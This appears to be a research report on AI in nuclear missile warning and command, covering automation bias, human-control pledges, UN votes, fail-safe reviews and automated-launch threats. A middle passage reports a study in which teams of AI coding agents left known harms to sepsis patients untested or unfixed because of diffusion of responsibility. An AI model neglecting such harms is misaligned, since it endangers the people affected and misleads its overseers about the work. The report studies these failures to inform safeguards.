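Better explanations may not solve the problem. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs made people question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. DIU's request for "transparent reasoning" could therefore increase misplaced trust if officers mistook reading a fluent explanation for checking the evidence.

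Some recent work is closer to nuclear decisions but does not provide comparable error rates. The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop with military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis to consider how group dynamics and machine outputs affect judgement. The simulation included uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. A workshop like this can reveal problems that an aircraft quiz would miss. To measure those problems, researchers would need to run many warning crews through the same false alarms, with and without the AI.

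### Leaders under pressure

A president would have to decide whether to believe a warning and then how to respond. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* argues that cognitive biases and emotional responses can distort such decisions and make escalation more likely. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes research in which people who favoured punitive domestic policies, such as the death penalty, tended to be more willing to use nuclear weapons.

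The same article describes how a clearly inferior option can make another look acceptable, as when an inflated sticker price makes a car salesman's "deal" seem attractive. Software that recommends responses could have this effect without making any factual errors. If it listed a strike on every Soviet-era silo beside a strike on ten, the smaller strike might seem moderate, even though either would begin a nuclear war if the warning was false.

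Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, and Herbert Lin, who proposed the six criteria for low-risk uses of AI, discussed the problem in a 2020 essay, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* lists the essay among readings on subjects such as psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. The page warns that "AI deceptions and the deceptions of our own minds" may make nuclear wars inevitable unless governments eliminate the weapons.

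"Inevitable" is stronger than the evidence supports, since people caught the Cold War false alarms and the false ship report. But the two kinds of deception could reinforce each other. A frightened leader who overestimated the danger would find an AI's mistaken warning far more convincing, and the warning would then seem to justify the fear.

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper presented in June, argues that AI decision support may systematically push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. The aircraft experiments cannot test this because they measured whether people identified an aircraft correctly, not what they chose to do about it. The claim is plausible for software that recommends strikes but less convincing for software that looks for signs of a false alarm, which could push leaders towards restraint.

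### Could AI agents replace the conference?

Cold War procedures brought more people onto the call because one person might accept a false warning. A government could try to do this in software by having several AI agents examine a warning, criticise each other's work and report a joint conclusion. The agents could confer in seconds. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent, but they used software and consulting tasks, not missile warning.

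In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance lives against money. In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same AI model.

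Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. In sepsis detection, the gap was largest for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. Its teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's, missing about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. For two older models, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An agent's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies would behave.

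The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to fix the program, often because the fault was outside their assigned part. The table compares other arrangements with the ordinary team, averaged across the models.

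| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Share of the gain explained by testing, finding and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

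The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Results were similar for the consulting tasks, in which teams wrote proposals for ethically difficult clients. An independent ethics lead improved the work of the model with the clearest gap.

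The explanation is less certain than the gains. An AI model was given the final result of each run before it judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program or ignored a problem. On the recommender task, these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the five models. All the models came from one company.

"Safety" also means something different in missile warning. The sepsis program scored higher for treating more of the ill patients, and treating healthy people only cost money. A warning system that followed the same principle would report more attacks, including more false ones. A safety lead for missile warning would need instructions about both missed attacks and false alarms.

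The agents' tendency to keep to their own task may carry over to attack warning. If one agent read the satellite data, another read the radar data and a third wrote the report, the radar agent might correctly record that it detected nothing without asking why the report still gave a high probability of attack. A group chat among the agents might expose the conflict, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on one.

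Human conferences have had the same problem. The alarm of 3 June 1980, for example, was slow to end. But the officers on that call could see different data, and NORAD's commander was clearly responsible for judging whether the attack was real. AI agents that all read the same merged assessment would have no separate data to compare, and because models share many errors, their agreement would add little evidence.

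Clear responsibility would be easier to reproduce. A government could make one agent responsible for checking whether the sensors agreed and for alerting an officer if they didn't. This agent should have less authority than the lead agent in the experiment, which could change any file. That power is useful for repairing a program, but in missile warning it could let a mistaken lead overwrite the only sensor reading that contradicted the alarm. The lead should be able to halt the report and call a person, who should still be able to see each sensor's original result.

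## Human-control pledges and fail-safe reviews

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to launch, but the officers who caught the Cold War false alarms worked earlier in the process, checking the warnings.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It repeated the promise in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024).

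The word "informing" could extend the promise to missile warning, because an assessment of an attack informs the president's decision. But governments have not fully specified which actions count as critical, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A government could therefore claim to comply even if an officer only read out the software's conclusion.

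France, the United Kingdom and the United States used similar words in a joint paper in July 2022. Jack Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the paper does not mention AI. The State Department also put the sentence in a draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI, then removed it. Su and colleagues report that officials from countries without nuclear weapons had objected, partly because they feared the sentence might make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. The final declaration does not mention nuclear weapons, although the Arms Control Association writes that it recommends a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

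On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This wording is narrower than the 2022 review's because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. The affirmation is also not binding.

Congress's statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 says that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the validation of orders and the need for positive human action to carry out the president's decision. Both examples apply to the president's orders rather than to incoming attack warnings.

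The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025). The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also warned that AI could leave less time to respond, produce false outputs and introduce automation bias. The demand's reach depends on what each country counts as part of these systems. The American definition includes the systems that inform leaders about the situation, but Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software. A government using a narrow definition could accept the resolution without applying it to its satellites and radars.

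| Text | Status | Covers the launch decision? | Covers detection, merging of data and assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Executive policy | Yes | Possibly, through "informing" |
| Joint French, British and American paper, July 2022 | Political pledge | Yes | Possibly, through "informing" |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Political pledge | Yes | No |
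| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Yes, especially how crews carry it out | Not explicitly |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Recommendation | Yes | Probably, depending on the definition |

None of these texts requires independent sensors, access to the original data or time for officers to confer.

The American pledge may also be less secure than it looks, because a president can replace a posture review without asking Congress. How much weight the 2022 wording carries under Donald Trump is therefore uncertain. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". His statement supports the principle but is less specific than the 2022 wording about the information that reaches the president.

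### How countries voted

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands".

An earlier committee vote on 6 November had a similar result, with 115 in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia voted against. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel and North Korea also voted against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

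The Assembly also adopted a wider resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The American delegation had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but now objected that the text could lead to a global system for controlling AI.

The nuclear resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended that November with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). These talks cover weapons that select and attack targets, so any rules they produce may not apply to missile warning.

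Some nuclear-armed states have said very little about human control of nuclear weapons. Pakistan endorsed a 2024 document that included human control of nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. However, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open doing so later.

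### What "human in the loop" used to mean

According to the Arms Control Association, the phrase historically described a person who would "verify and analyze the information" from the warning and command systems, deal with technical problems and make launch decisions.

The officers who caught the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 did the first two jobs. They compared displays with sensor data, telephoned other command posts and questioned the equipment. None of them could order a launch, so a pledge that covered only the launch order would not protect their work.

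The Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, shows how much a machine can decide even when a person takes the final step. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

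Dead Hand would arguably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording, because the officer still had to decide whether to launch. But that decision followed automated findings that an attack had taken place and that the leaders were dead. If the officer could not check either finding, human control meant little more than accepting or rejecting them. Dead Hand was still stricter than any current pledge in one respect, because it used several kinds of physical evidence.

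Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is more worried about AI outside the formal nuclear system. Intelligence software, conventional sensors and chatbots all help shape what leaders believe during a crisis, and leaders may not know that AI was involved. An error in one of these systems could spread to others before it reached the president. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The standard format of the false ship report of 2026, for example, hid the chatbot's role in it.

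Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. In the same month, however, a warning squadron accepted SciTec's AI-based software for the American missile-warning satellites, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

Isabelle Williams, a senior director at a nuclear security organisation, makes a similar argument in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026. She asks what meaningful control would mean if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or if AI sped up events so much that people needed it to keep up.

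Su and colleagues note that governments have been more specific about conventional weapons than nuclear ones. In UN discussions, states have said that operators need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings, and must be able to change its mission or switch it off. A similar rule that missile-warning operators must have enough information would be closer to the Cold War checks than the current nuclear pledges are.

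The Arms Control Association proposes a "firebreak" between the systems that detect an attack and those that authorise a launch. A person would have to carry the result from one to the other, so a false alarm could not set off a launch procedure automatically. This would keep some of the separation that helped in June 1980 between assessing an attack and responding to it. The firebreak would not help much if that person saw only a merged score, because they would pass along any mistake in it.

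### The case for a narrow pledge

Supporters of a narrow pledge can answer that governments are more likely to agree to it. Two rivals can promise not to let a machine order a launch, and neither has to reveal how its satellites work or which data its software combines. Shanahan considers automated launch relatively easy to prohibit and calls the Biden–Xi statement "an important beginning". Su and colleagues recommend easily achievable near-term goals, such as an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, to keep discussions going.

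The votes on resolution 80/23 seem to support this view. China and the United States had accepted a sentence about the launch decision, but no nuclear-armed state voted for the wider demand. But the votes don't prove that the wider scope was the obstacle. The United States objected to the other AI resolution over global regulation, and governments may have disliked other parts of the nuclear text.

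Building on the pledge is harder. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that there are still no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold governments to account. Nearly two years after the Biden–Xi statement, the nuclear-armed states had not held sustained talks on putting the principle into practice. Kimball proposes a formal commitment to human control, technical talks on firebreaks, independent audits, and regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations.

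A narrow pledge is still worth having because it rules out one dangerous use of AI and governments give up little by making it. But it would be harmful if they treated it as proof that their warning systems were safe.

### Limiting the risk instead of prescribing a human

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want the United States and China to build on their statement by agreeing on a maximum risk of accidental launch, and suggest a limit of one in 10 million per year. They base the idea on nuclear power regulation, where American regulators at first only prescribed safety features and later also estimated the chance of an accident.

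The calculation would use an event tree, which follows an error through each check that might stop it. Suppose software produces one serious false warning a year. Automatic checks miss one in 100, and the duty officer accepts 8.3% of those that get through, the rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice. Higher command centres accept one in 100 of the warnings that the officer passes on, and leaders respond to one in 100 of those by launching. The annual risk is:

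1 × 0.01 × 0.083 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000000083

That is about one in 12 million, which is just within the limit. Suppose instead that the higher command centres see the same merged assessment as the officer and accept half of the warnings the officer passes on. The risk rises to about one in 240,000, roughly 40 times the limit. The same people take part in both cases, so a rule requiring human involvement would treat the two systems as equally safe.

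This approach is very hard to apply because showing directly that the risk is below one in 10 million a year, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. Analysts would instead have to estimate how often each check fails and how often the checks fail together. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human behaviour and organisational culture poorly, and that countries may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. Even so, an event tree could help engineers compare two designs and find checks that depend on the same data.

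### What a fail-safe review would test

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to reduce the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Governments are supposed to repeat it periodically. Unlike a treaty, it does not need a rival's agreement, and a government can act on the findings while keeping them secret.

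Williams argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews. The table pairs each assumption with a test suggested by the Cold War alarms and the experiments on machine advice.

| Assumption | How AI could undermine it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Systems behave largely as designed | A model may react unpredictably to unfamiliar data | Recreate the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 on the current system, then add new faults |
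| Human judgement remains central | Officers may see only the software's conclusion | Give crews a false warning that one sensor contradicts, and time how long they take to notice |
| Engineers can adequately test the technology | Developers may retrain the model after the review | Repeat the tests after every major update, using cases the developers have not seen |

Reviewers could also switch off the AI during an exercise to see whether the crew could still assess an attack. In a separate exercise, they could start with a briefing for the president and trace every statement back to its source. This might reveal AI in the adjacent systems that worry Shanahan, especially if the software kept the kind of provenance record that DIU has requested.

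The review team would need expertise in both AI and nuclear operations. Williams observes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. Su and colleagues say reviewers should also consider technical failures of AI models and threats to information security.

Little information is public about completed reviews. Su and colleagues refer to an American review in 2022 but give no findings. That review could not have tested the version of the missile-warning software that the Space Force accepted in 2025. Williams calls for AI-informed reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Secret reviews could make each country's system safer, but they would do little to reassure its rivals unless governments released some of the results.

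### Why a leader might want to remove the human

Pledges and reviews assume that governments want to keep control of their weapons, but Schwartz and Horowitz studied a reason a leader might deliberately give it up. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A machine programmed to launch would do so regardless, so the threat might seem more credible.

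The experiment tested this with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants in Britain first read a warning from Vladimir Putin that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons but told NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions Putin kept control of the launch, while in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

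The first study, in September 2023, included 800 members of the public. Its automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study, in February 2024, dropped that sentence to make the test harder. The third, in October 2024, used the same wording as the second and surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs). All the MPs read both nuclear threats.

Even without automation, an explicit nuclear threat made participants more likely to expect a nuclear attack. In the first study, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. The next table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

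| Effect of automating the threat | First public study (800) | Second public study (about 1,060) | MPs (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

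*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes automated threats as more credible and better at making people back down. Only the first study fully supports both claims. The second supports greater credibility, and the survey of MPs supports greater effectiveness.

The result for MPs matters most because they are closer to real decisions. It is also puzzling, because they became less willing to defy Russia even though they did not think a nuclear attack was much more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

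A real leader would probably find it harder to gain this advantage. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was on, but a government would struggle to prove that it had no hidden way to stop the launch. The researchers don't recommend such a system, and they found that explicit nuclear threats also increased public support for military spending in the target country.

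The experiments tested automated launch, not software that helps people assess a warning, so they strengthen the case for a narrow pledge. A binding ban on automated launch would address the danger directly, but Russia, the country in the scenario, has made no clear official commitment to human control. Automation would also mean that any false alarm could trigger a launch. In the scenario, Russia's AI would act as soon as its early-warning systems reported a NATO missile or strike aircraft, and no officer could check the report against another sensor or tell the leadership that it was wrong.
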